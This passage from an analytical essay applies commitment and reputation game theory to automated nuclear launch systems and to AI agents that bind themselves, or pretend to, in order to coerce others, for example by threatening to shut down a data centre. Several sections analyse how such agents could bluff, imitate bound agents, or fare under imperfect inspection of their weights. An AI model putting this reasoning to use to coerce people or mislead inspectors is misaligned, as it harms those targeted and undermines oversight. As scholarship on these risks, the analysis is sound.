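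The mechanism depends on how little time Soviet leaders had. Korobushin said that radar would confirm an incoming attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. A leader who expects to lose his missiles, or his life, within 14 minutes has a strong reason to launch at once, even though the alarm may be false. Perimeter would have removed most of that reason, because he could activate it and wait, and his country could retaliate without him if the attack was real. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and therefore no launch order.

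Perimeter had to reassure Soviet leaders, who could question its designers and watch its tests. Washington's beliefs made no difference for this purpose. Secrecy even helped, because evidence that could convince an enemy that a machine works may also show how to disable it.

The evidence for this motive is mainly what participants told a journalist many years later, and the motive flatters them. Korobushin did not mention restraint when he described the system to Hines. He said Soviet force planning had relied on launching a retaliatory strike while the attack was in progress, and he allowed only that leaders might have had some concept of deterrence. Podvig treats Perimeter as protection against a strike on the leadership. Such protection could have calmed Soviet leaders whether or not its designers intended it to, so self-restraint is more convincing as an effect than as the original aim.

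The Soviet Union wanted to be able to retaliate, and it wanted its leaders to know that they did not have to act immediately. Either purpose explains why it would pay for Perimeter and keep it secret, even though a secret machine did nothing to frighten the United States.

### An experiment on threats carried out by computer

There is no historical record of a government using an automated launch system to extract a concession. In *Delegating Destruction*, published in International Organization, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used survey experiments to test whether such a threat would work better than an ordinary one. They reasoned that leaders have every incentive to back away from nuclear war with another nuclear power, while a computer has no such incentive unless someone programs it in. An automated system should therefore make a threat more believable, even when its aim is conquest.

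The experiment's scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that he will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, Putin himself would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, Russian artificial intelligence systems would make that decision, launching a weapon as soon as early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

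Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None found; about 39% in both versions |
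| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | None found |

In Study 1, strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9% of respondents under the ordinary threat to 20% under the automated one, but between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty commitment to Estonia and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. They had also expected the automated threat to make respondents more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, but found no significant effects. Fear of Russia was already high in both groups, which left little room for an increase.

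The wording of Study 1 may have exaggerated the contrast, because it said that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and a real system might well include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for Study 2, along with the matching sentence about Putin. Respondents still thought nuclear use more likely under the automated threat, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. There is thus better evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the public than that it changes what the public wants to do.

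In the data-centre game, yielding removes all risk of a shutdown. An automated weapon might still launch by accident after the target yields, so the target has to consider how much yielding would reduce the risk. With the stakes used earlier, it should yield only if *q* − *a* is above one tenth, where *q* is the chance of a launch if it resists and *a* the chance if it complies. In Study 1, automation raised the average estimate of *q* by 12.3 points and that of *a* by more than 13, so the gap between them did not widen. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down got the system switched off, but Putin does not promise this in his threat.

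### Why the Members of Parliament answered differently

The politicians gave almost the reverse of the public's answers in Study 2. They thought nuclear use was equally likely under both threats, but fewer supported crossing the line when the threat was automated (p ≈ .02). A target that cared only about its average losses would make the same decision if its estimate of *q* stayed the same.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody can reason with, and uncertainty about a catastrophe may have made them cautious. Or they may have thought that blaming a computer would make retreat easier to justify to voters. In the game, the second explanation reduces the target's loss from complying. If half of the target's loss of 10 were humiliation, and blaming a machine removed it, the threshold for yielding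 would fall from 10% to 5% with no change in *q*. A binding could then help the claimant by giving the target an excuse, even if it did not make the threat more believable.

Both explanations came after the result, and the sample was small, at 117 politicians. Each politician read both versions in random order, which yielded more data from the sample but may have let some of them guess the experiment's purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research to defend this design. They also concede that the lack of an effect on credibility among politicians somewhat limits the incentive to automate, since politicians influence policy more directly than the public does.

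### What the respondents already knew

In both versions of the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that someone has turned the launch system on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these confirmations to compare strong forms of the two threats. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a verified binding and does not show how much people would concede to a leader who only claimed to have handed the decision to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about whether a leader had done so could make the threat less effective, and they leave the precise role of that uncertainty to future research.

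Even when the agencies had confirmed that the system was on, the politicians put the chance of a launch at about 39%, although a system that worked as Putin described would have made a launch close to inevitable. They may have expected an override, a technical failure or a last-minute order to turn the system off. The agencies' confirmation did not establish what the system would do or whether it would stay on.

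If foreign intelligence agencies don't help, a leader would have to persuade the target himself. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a demonstration or test of the system, public statements that would be embarrassing to go back on, and private messages to the target. They add that whether the target believes him will also depend on the stakes, the country's technical ability and its leader's appetite for risk.

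Each suggestion has limits when the claimant may be bluffing. A test shows that a system can work, but a leader who intends to leave it switched off can run the same test. Foreign observers could not even tell from the Soviet test of 1984 what kind of system they were looking at. A claimant can easily lie in a private message, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which private statements did increase credibility. Public statements carry a risk for a bluffer that a bound claimant avoids, because if the target resists and no launch follows, everyone can see that the claim was false. But a claimant would prefer binding itself to bluffing only if this exposure were worse for it than carrying out the threat, which means losing 50 by shutting down the site in the data-centre game and nuclear war in the nuclear case.

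### Leaving the adversary to guess

A government could also decline to say whether its system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the American policy of not saying outright whether it would defend Taiwan. The ambiguity leaves the target somewhat uncertain and avoids the reputational damage and risk of escalation that an explicit announcement would bring. Russia's published nuclear doctrine may work in a similar way. Since 2020, it has allowed the use of nuclear weapons if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. Podvig notes that this provision may be meant to complicate an attacker's calculations and need not describe how Russian forces would actually operate.

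Ambiguity about whether a nuclear response is automated especially suits governments that have not automated it, because nobody can catch them in a lie. But it also gives the target no new information, so the target keeps its prior. In Study 1, respondents found a third version of the scenario, with only an implicit nuclear threat, less credible and less effective than either explicit version. That version was vague about the threat itself, not about whether the response was automated, but the finding suggests that a government may lose influence by being vague.

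Schwartz and Horowitz say that their argument requires the target to see a non-zero probability that the claim is true. They think that even an uncertain claim could make a threat more credible, because the target would suspect that the country had "perhaps" reduced human control. This is reasonable as a statement about credibility, but a more credible threat may still not make the target give in. In the data-centre game, yielding is the target's better choice only if it thinks the probability that the claim is true is above 10%.

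Even a doubtful claim of automation can make a target yield if the target is already close to its threshold, because suspected automation adds to the risk that an ordinary threat carries. Suppose the target thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that confirmed automation would raise its estimate of *q* by 12.3 percentage points, as in Study 1. The claim then adds about 2.5 points. A target that started at 8% would end up at 10.5% and yield, while one that started at 5% would still resist.

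If the threatened act would do the target 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, and compliance still did 10, the threshold would drop to one in a thousand. Nuclear threats may sometimes be like this. But complying can also do great harm, and in the Estonian scenario it means abandoning an ally that NATO has promised to defend. Schwartz and Horowitz mention Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite loss. Taken literally, this argument would reduce the threshold to zero, and a target would have to give in to every bluffer who claimed to have a doomsday machine. If two of them made opposite demands, it would have no way to act.

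A government also needs a reason to assign a non-zero probability to an automated system it cannot see. A rival that wanted such a system only to make threats would do better to bluff than to build it, like the claimant in the data-centre game. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter for purposes that did not depend on Americans believing it existed, so a government facing Russia today has grounds to suspect an automated system even when Russia says nothing about one.

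## Bindings that are observed with error

American intelligence watched the Soviet test of 1984 without understanding what it had seen. A target that examined an AI claimant's weights, or watched it in rehearsals, might also end up with evidence that was useful but far from conclusive. Suppose its tests distinguish bound agents from unbound ones correctly nine times in ten. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that for commitments in general, the advantage of moving first "is eliminated when there is even a slight amount of noise". If so, a 10% error rate could remove all of the advantage that a visible binding gives, rather than a modest part of it. Other economists soon disputed this, and students in a laboratory did not behave as he predicted, but his argument identifies a real weakness in commitments that others see imperfectly.

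### Bagwell's game

In Bagwell's example, a leader moves first, a follower responds, and each chooses S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, who each modeled a market with two firms. In Stackelberg's model, one firm sets its output before the other, and in Cournot's, both choose at once. A leader that chooses S produces a large quantity, and a follower that chooses S produces a small one, which leaves more of the market to the leader. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, with the leader's first.

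| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does, but the leader's payoff is 2 higher if the follower plays S. The follower's payoff is 1 lower if it doesn't match the leader.

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader plays C, the follower expects this and also plays C, and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move, the leader can play S, the follower will match it, and the leader gets 5.

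Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is occasionally wrong. If the leader were certain to play S, the follower would know this in advance, treat any report of C as an error, and play S regardless. The leader could then secretly switch to C and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower likewise dismisses any report of S and plays C. The leader gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching to S. Both playing C is therefore the only equilibrium without randomising, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

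Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, describes the problem as a loss of trust in the signal. The follower has already worked out what the leader will do before the report arrives. If reports were never wrong, one could prove the follower mistaken, but because they are sometimes wrong, the follower can always dismiss a conflicting report as an error. Similarly, a target convinced that every claimant is bound would disregard a test result suggesting that a particular claimant is not.

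### What randomising restores

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the error rate is small, his game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

Suppose the error rate is 10% and the leader plays S 90% of the time. When the follower receives a report of C, it is equally likely that the leader played S and the report is wrong (0.9 × 0.1) or that the leader played C and the report is right (0.1 × 0.9), so the follower is willing to play either move. A report of S is right 81 times in 82, so the follower answers it with S.

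The leader must also be willing to randomise, so S and C must give it the same expected payoff. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and the follower playing S raises it by 2, so the leader's choice of S must raise the chance that the follower plays S by exactly one half. This happens if the follower plays S after 37.5% of the reports of C. The follower then plays S with probability 93.75% if the leader played S, and 43.75% if the leader played C. The leader's expected payoff is 3 + 2 × 0.9375 = 4.875 from either move, so a 10% error rate removes one eighth of its advantage.

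The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 10% of the time. The follower answers every report of C with C and 62.5% of the reports of S with S, and the leader gets 4.125. Bagwell's equilibrium, in which the leader gets 4, still exists.

If reports are wrong with probability *e*, a follower who believes every report plays S with probability 1 − *e* when the leader plays S and *e* when it does not. The difference, 1 − 2*e*, is the largest that any use of the report can produce. The leader needs a difference of at least one half, so both randomised equilibria disappear once the error rate passes 25%. Turocy finds the same limit by computation.

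| Error rate | Leader usually plays S | Leader seldom plays S | No randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.99 | 4.01 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.875 | 4.125 | 4 |
| 20% | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | none | none | 4 |

At 25%, the two randomised equilibria merge into a range of equilibria in which the leader may play S with any probability from one quarter to three quarters.

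A fully opaque agent corresponds to an error rate of 50%, because the report is then no better than a coin flip. The leader's advantage disappears at a much lower error rate, so the leader gets 4 whether the follower's reports are right 70% of the time or only 50%. The limit depends on how much the leader gives up by committing compared with what it gains. If S lowered the leader's payoff by 0.2 instead of 1, the advantage would last up to an error rate of 45%.

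Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory of which equilibrium rational players will choose, and it selects the one where the leader usually plays S. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of the reply to any number of players. It shows that at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation approximately survives small errors, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences. Neither result explains why a leader that is indifferent between S and C would play S exactly 90% of the time.

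### When the follower has doubts about the leader

The follower in Bagwell's model ignores the report because it is already certain what the leader did. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think people are rarely so certain about someone they have not observed, because the leader may be irrational, have unusual preferences or hold mistaken beliefs. They argue that the leader may gain by committing as long as the follower can learn something by looking.

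With Bagwell's payoffs, a moderate amount of doubt is enough. Suppose that 15% of leaders always play S, 15% always play C, and the rest choose freely. Whatever the free leaders do, the chance that the leader played S is between 15% and 85%. A report that is wrong one time in ten outweighs any belief held with less than 90% confidence, so the follower believes every report. A free leader then averages 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C, and plays S without randomising. This is the only equilibrium. Bagwell's equilibrium would return if only 5% of leaders always played S and 5% always played C, because the follower could then be more than 90% sure of the leader's move before seeing the report.

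A target dealing with opaque AI agents may well have this much doubt. Training may have made some agents stubborn by accident, and others may have tried to bind themselves and failed. Because the target doesn't know which agents are bound, it can't rely on a bare claim, but it has a reason to take imperfect test results seriously.

### Errors of limited size

In Bagwell's game, either report can follow either move. Other kinds of error are more limited and never produce a report far from the true move. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studies two firms that can each choose any quantity in a range. The follower sees a figure that is close to the leader's true output but not exact.

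Their model comes from a 1999 paper by Maggi, which is mainly about leaders with private information. For leaders without it, Maggi found that Bagwell's result still holds in equilibria without randomising. If the follower expected a large output, the leader could earn more by producing slightly less, because the follower would nearly always see a figure it considered normal and would not react. The same temptation arises at every output except Cournot's.

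But an equilibrium of this kind may require strange behaviour from the follower. If the leader produced far more than the Cournot quantity, the follower would receive a report that the Cournot quantity could not have generated, yet it might still have to act as if the leader had produced that quantity. Greinecker and colleagues require the follower to respond sensibly to every report it could receive. If the errors are small enough, the leader's average profit in every equilibrium that meets this requirement is at least close to what it would earn under perfect observation. The leader must randomise to achieve this. The requirement has no effect in Bagwell's own game, because no report there rules out either move.

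A yes-or-no test of whether an AI agent is bound is like Bagwell's report if it can mistake any unbound agent for a bound one, and more like the thermometer if it can be wrong only about agents close to the borderline.

The follower may also observe a binding accurately without learning exactly what the leader will do. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies a leader that publicly restricts itself to a group of quantities and chooses one of them later. If each group is an unbroken range, the leader never does worse than its lowest payoff without commitment, but with other groupings it can. In one example, the leader restricts itself to a narrow range of small quantities and earns about 0.08, although it would earn about 0.12 if no restriction were possible. It chooses this range because the only other group allows an even worse outcome, which the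 follower may come to expect. An AI agent that can rule out only some of its options may therefore be worse off than one that can rule out none.

### When others see an agent's values only some of the time

An inspection may also fail in a way the inspector notices. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a follower who sees the leader's move perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. The leader knows *p* but not whether the follower has seen the move. The model could describe an AI agent that edits its own values when its rivals can only sometimes read the edit.

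In their example, both sides get 6 if neither commits nor gives way. A leader that commits gets 7 if the follower gives way and 4 if it does not. Suppose the follower expects every leader to commit, and so gives way unless it sees that the leader has not. If it sees this with probability *p*, a leader that skips the commitment gets 6 when the follower sees and 10 when the follower gives way by mistake, for an average of 10 − 4*p*. Once *p* reaches three quarters, this is no better than the 7 from committing, so leaders commit. If *p* is two thirds or less, they do not. In between, they randomise. At *p* = 70%, for example, a leader commits two times in three and averages 6.4.

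With Bagwell's payoffs, the leader plays S every time and gets the full 5 once the follower's chance of seeing the move exceeds one half. A follower who sees the move half the time and otherwise guesses by coin flip is right 75% of the time, which is also the accuracy at which noisy reports begin to support commitment. But at that accuracy the leader gets only 4.5 if the follower cannot tell which reports are wrong. A follower who has clearly seen C cannot dismiss it as an error, so the leader has less opportunity to cheat. An agent that wants others to believe its binding should therefore prefer a test that sometimes gives no verdict to one that sometimes gives a wrong one.

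The follower can do worse when the leader knows its move will be seen. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the follower gets 2 in that case, but 6 if everyone knows it cannot see the move. If the leader cannot tell whether the follower has seen the move, however, seeing it helps the follower. At *p* = 70%, a follower who saw the move averages 3.33 and one who did not averages 2.67. A target would therefore like to inspect the claimant while the claimant believes the target can't.

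### When looking has a price

A follower who is certain of the leader's move will not pay to check it, and a leader who knows this has no reason to commit. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games even a small cost of looking reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could look. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, they find that commitment also loses all its value in contests where the follower must pay to see the leader's effort.

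Here too, Bagwell's game has an equilibrium in which the leader keeps its entire advantage. Suppose looking reveals the leader's move perfectly but lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1. If the leader plays S 90% of the time, the follower averages 2.1 whether it looks or plays S without looking. If the follower looks half the time, the leader gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a similar equilibrium in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

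Whether a commitment keeps its value when the follower must give up some payoff to observe it therefore depends on the details of the game and on how the players calculate. Morgan and Várdy themselves find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational but choose better options more often than worse ones. The follower then has a reason to look, because the leader may have made a mistake.

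### What students did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction with real money at Humboldt University in Berlin. The leader's payoffs had the same structure as in Bagwell's game. The leader got 4.80 marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. The limit on the error rate was again 25%.

One hundred and twenty economics students took part in three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. They played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In one group, the followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The error rate was 1% in one of these groups and 10% in the other. Another 22 students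 played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

| Error rate | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fit the first round fairly well when errors were frequent enough to notice, but it failed once the players had some experience. In the last round, leaders facing a 1% error rate chose S more often than leaders whose followers always saw their choices correctly. Huck and Müller attribute part of this to boredom, because some leaders in the group without errors seem to have switched to C for a change, while the envelopes kept the others interested.

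Followers mostly trusted the report. The envelope showed S 212 times, and they answered with C only 16 times, or 7.5%. Leaders learned this, and it made S worth choosing. At a 10% error rate, a leader in Bagwell's game facing a follower who always trusts the report would average 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C.

Huck and Müller could not reject van Damme and Hurkens's prediction that leaders play S 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the error rate. The test was weak because only 11 leaders played all ten rounds and followers saw few reports of C in the later rounds. A simpler explanation is that the students believed the reports they saw. An AI target might do the same, or it might reason like Bagwell's follower, and a claimant would need to know which. Two of the 11 leaders almost always chose C because they thought it less risky. A leader who chose S got only 1.60 marks if the follower chose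 C. An agent that bound itself to a threat would risk a far larger loss if the target misread it.

### How a threat differs

Bagwell's leader gives up some of its payoff every time it plays S, but being bound lowers a claimant's payoff only if the target resists. Suppose the target in the data-centre game has a test that is wrong 10% of the time. If the target is certain that the claimant is bound, it yields whatever the test result. The claimant then gets 10 whether or not it is bound, so, unlike Bagwell's leader, it gains nothing by staying unbound. There is therefore an equilibrium without randomising in which every claimant binds itself and every target yields. The result of Güth and colleagues does not establish how small errors affect such a game, because it excludes coincidences like these two equal payoffs.

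A noisy test can sustain this kind of equilibrium, which a tiny cost or an occasional accident was enough to upset when nobody could see a binding at all. Suppose half of all claimants are bound. After a result of "not bound", the chance that the claimant is in fact bound is exactly 10%, so the target does equally well by yielding or resisting. If the target resists after a fraction *t* of these results, a bound claimant loses 60 × 0.1 × *t*, or 6*t*, and an unbound one loses 10 × 0.9 × *t*, or 9*t*. Binding therefore saves the claimant 3*t*, which can offset the cost of binding.

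If binding lowers the claimant's payoff by 0.01, the target needs to resist after only one "not bound" result in 300, and the claimant still averages 9.97. If binding doesn't lower the payoff but the target resists 1% of all demands by accident, it must also resist after about 17% of the "not bound" results. The claimant then averages 8.4, and about one encounter in 75 ends in a shutdown. Coercion can thus succeed with imperfect evidence, though it occasionally ends in disaster. The equilibrium in which nobody binds and the target always resists also remains possible.

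The test helps in this way only if its error rate is below one in seven. Above that, bound claimants lose more from test results that wrongly clear them than unbound ones lose from being found out. The limit is stricter than Bagwell's 25% because a bound claimant that meets resistance ends up 60 worse off than if the target had yielded. The more a threat would hurt the agent that makes it, the more accurate the evidence of its binding has to be. If a shutdown reduced the claimant's payoff by 990 instead of 50, the error rate would have to be below 1%.

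The students' habit of believing the report would also be dangerous here. If every claimant is bound and the target trusts a test with a 10% error rate, one demand in ten ends in a shutdown. The target then loses 19 on average, compared with 10 if it always yielded.

A claimant could reduce the damage by binding itself to carry out the threat only with some probability. Anything above 10% should be enough to make the target yield, and a lower probability means a smaller expected loss if the target resists. But the target has to estimate this probability, perhaps from what the agent did after earlier refusals. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study followers who infer a randomised commitment from a limited number of observations. They find that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, a randomised commitment that would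 be ideal under perfect observation performs badly if there is any uncertainty, because it leaves the follower on the borderline between two responses. They recommend moving the commitment slightly away from the borderline, and show that the leader's payoff then approaches the ideal as observations accumulate.

In the data centre, a claimant that shuts the site down after 12% of refusals is just above the target's threshold for yielding. But after 20 refusals, there is a 56% chance that the target has seen two shutdowns or fewer. That suggests a rate of 10% or less, which gives the target no reason to yield. If the claimant raised the rate to 30%, the chance of so few shutdowns would fall to about 4%, but the claimant's average loss per refusal would rise from 6 to 15.

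## Bargaining when some agents are bound and others pretend to be

Some AI agents may be unable to back down even though nobody chose this as a bargaining tactic. Training may have left an agent with a habit of never revising a demand, a fault may prevent it from receiving the instruction to stop, or a designer may have ordered it to hold out whatever happens. If a few agents are like this and no outsider can tell which, unbound agents can imitate them. The target still learns nothing from an agent's claim to be bound, but can no longer assume the claim is false.

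In the one-time threat game, pretending to be bound helps an agent only if more than one agent in ten is bound. A much smaller share of bound agents can matter when a claimant faces many targets in turn, or when both sides may be bound, because an agent's behavior over time then becomes evidence of whether it is bound.

### The chain store

The standard model comes from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store. The chain has a shop in each of many towns. One town at a time, a different competitor decides whether to open a shop there too. If one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. If everyone knows that the chain would rather share a market than fight over it, the chain can't frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few, even though that seems like the obvious strategy. In the last town the chain has nobody left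 to frighten, so it will share. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened before, which makes a fight in the second-to-last town pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability that the chain prefers to fight. In their worked case, a competitor gains 1/2 if the chain shares and loses 1/2 if it fights, so it stays out when it thinks a fight is more likely than not. If the chance that the chain prefers fighting is 10%, every competitor stays out until only three towns are left. With more than four towns left, even a chain that prefers to share would fight any entrant, because sharing once would reveal its preference and bring in all the later competitors.

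The bluff weakens near the end. With three towns left, an ordinary chain fights one time in three, so the overall chance of a fight is 40% (10% from chains that prefer fighting and 30% from ordinary ones), and the competitor enters. If the chain does fight, the next competitor raises its estimate that the chain prefers fighting from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. A second fight would raise it to 50%. In a longer series, even if only one chain in a thousand prefers fighting, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

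*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result without assuming that any firm likes price wars. In its model, competitors believe there is a small chance that the firm follows a simple rule, such as "always fight". Such a firm is a closer match for an AI agent that training has left stuck in a pattern. As that chance shrinks towards zero, price wars become rare, but the probability that the prospect of one deters a competitor need not shrink.

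In the data centre, the target's threshold is 10% instead of 50%, so a reputation can grow faster. A target resists only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is at most 10%. If bound claimants always carry out the threat, a shutdown after resistance must therefore raise the next target's estimate that the claimant is bound at least tenfold. Two shutdowns are enough to raise that estimate from one in a thousand to the threshold. However, an unbound claimant gains from a shutdown only if it makes more than five later targets give in. If the claimant values later gains less than present ones, each encounter must be worth more than five sixths as much to it as the one before, even if the series of targets never ends.

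Exposing a bluffer in private may not be enough to stop it. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a chain's reputation can survive even when every competitor knows that it is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. A target that secretly discovers a claimant is unbound might still yield, because the claimant could shut the site down to impress targets that have not found out.

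All this depends on where the bound agents come from. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) let the tough chain secretly choose in advance which towns it will fight in. An ordinary chain would imitate the tough one until the last town where the tough chain plans to fight, and share the market there. The competitor in that town has therefore learned nothing from the earlier fights and enters, as it would have at the start, so the tough chain would do better to drop that fight from its plan. The same reasoning applies to each earlier fight in turn, until none is left and competitors enter everywhere unopposed. Adolph and Wolfstetter find the same result when competitors see the plan with a small chance of error, but they rule out randomised plans, which might preserve some of the advantage.

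So the prior has to be based on agents that became bound for reasons other than winning negotiations, such as accidents or flaws in training. A designer's order counts only if the designer had some other purpose, because a designer who secretly orders agents to hold out in order to win is in the same position as Adolph and Wolfstetter's tough chain.

### When either side may be bound

The competitors in the chain-store model have no reputation of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a contest in which a single competitor returns repeatedly and may itself be unable to give way. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) turned this idea into a theory of bargaining.

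Suppose agents A and B must divide new computing capacity worth 1. They demand shares α<sub>A</sub> and α<sub>B</sub> that add up to more than 1. The prior probability that A is bound is z<sub>A</sub>, and the prior probability that B is bound is z<sub>B</sub>. A bound agent always repeats its demand, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. An unbound agent can either hold out or give in and take what the other's demand leaves. Each can harm the other only by making it wait.

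An unbound agent avoids proposing a compromise because a bound agent never would, so the proposal would reveal that it was unbound. The other agent, which might still be bound, could then repeat its demand and wait. Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers often enough, the agent that has revealed itself gives in almost immediately. Any retreat from the original demand therefore amounts to accepting the other side's, and it makes no difference who makes offers when.

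Let both agents demand 0.6, and let both have a discount rate of 1. If the unit of time is 100 days, this means that an agreement loses about 1% of its value with each day of delay. By giving in now, A gets 0.4, so waiting a day loses it about 0.004. If B gives in during that day, A gains an extra 0.2. The two balance if B gives in with a probability of 2% a day. If B were more likely than that to give in, A would always wait, and if B were less likely to, A would give in at once. In equilibrium, each side gives in at the rate that leaves the other willing to do either. Abreu and Gul's general formula for A's rate is

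λ<sub>A</sub> = r<sub>B</sub>(1 − α<sub>A</sub>) / (α<sub>A</sub> + α<sub>B</sub> − 1),

where r<sub>B</sub> is B's discount rate. B's rate has the same form with the letters exchanged. Here both rates are 0.4/0.2 = 2 per 100 days.

Only unbound agents give in, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be bound. If an agent has a prior probability *z* of being bound and is expected to give in at rate λ, the probability that it is bound after holding out for time *t* is *z*e<sup>λ*t*</sup>. This reaches 100% at time −ln(*z*)/λ. With a rate of 2% per day, A would reach 100% after 115 days if its prior is 10%, and B would reach it after 230 days if its prior is 1%.

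These dates cannot both be right. On day 115, an unbound B would know that A was bound and would give in at once. An unbound A that had held out almost that long would expect this and wait, so it would no longer be giving in at the rate that keeps B willing to wait. The probabilities that A and B are bound must therefore reach 100% on the same day, which requires B's to jump from 1% to 10% if B holds out at the start. Since a bound B always holds out, this happens only if B's overall probability of holding out at the start is 10%. B, the side less likely to be bound, therefore concedes at once with probability 90% (about 91% if it is unbound). Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, writes this probability as 1 − z<sub>B</sub>z<sub>A</sub><sup>−λ<sub>B</sub>/λ<sub>A</sub></sup>, which here is 1 − 0.01/0.1.

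An unbound A therefore gets 0.6 90% of the time and the equivalent of 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.58. An unbound B averages 0.40, the same as it would get by always giving in at once. Because the two rates are equal, only the ratio of the priors matters, so priors of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would give A the same 90% chance of winning immediately.

If A really were bound, it would average about 0.579, slightly less than an imitator, because it would keep waiting even when B was bound too. So a secret binding isn't worth choosing here, just as it wasn't in the one-time game.

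A can easily lose its advantage. If it demands 0.8 instead of 0.6 and is just as likely to be bound to it, A's rate drops to 0.5 and B's to 1. Both then need about 460 days to reach 100%, so B doesn't need to catch up and never gives in at the start. A's average falls from 0.58 to 0.40. The same happens if A keeps its demand at 0.6 but is twice as impatient as B.

### What holding out costs

The table shows how different priors affect the outcome when both agents demand 0.6 and are equally patient. "Value lost" is the average share of the total that delay and permanent deadlock destroy.

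| Prior for A | Prior for B | Who may give in at once | Unbound A averages | Unbound B averages | Value lost | Chance that both are bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | B, with probability 90% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 20% | A, with probability 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 11% | 1 in 50 |
| 50% | 50% | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 34% | 1 in 4 |

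Evenly matched agents waste the most. When each has a 10% prior probability of being bound, half of all negotiations end within 17 days, but the long ones lose a lot of value, and on average each unbound agent does no better than if it had given in on the first day. Most of the loss comes from late agreements. A negotiation never ends only if both agents are bound, which happens one time in a hundred.

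If both agents are bound in this model, they get nothing, but binding threats could leave them worse off. If each had bound itself to shut down the data centre unless its demands were met by midnight, neither could concede and both would lose the site.

### What others know about how an agent is built

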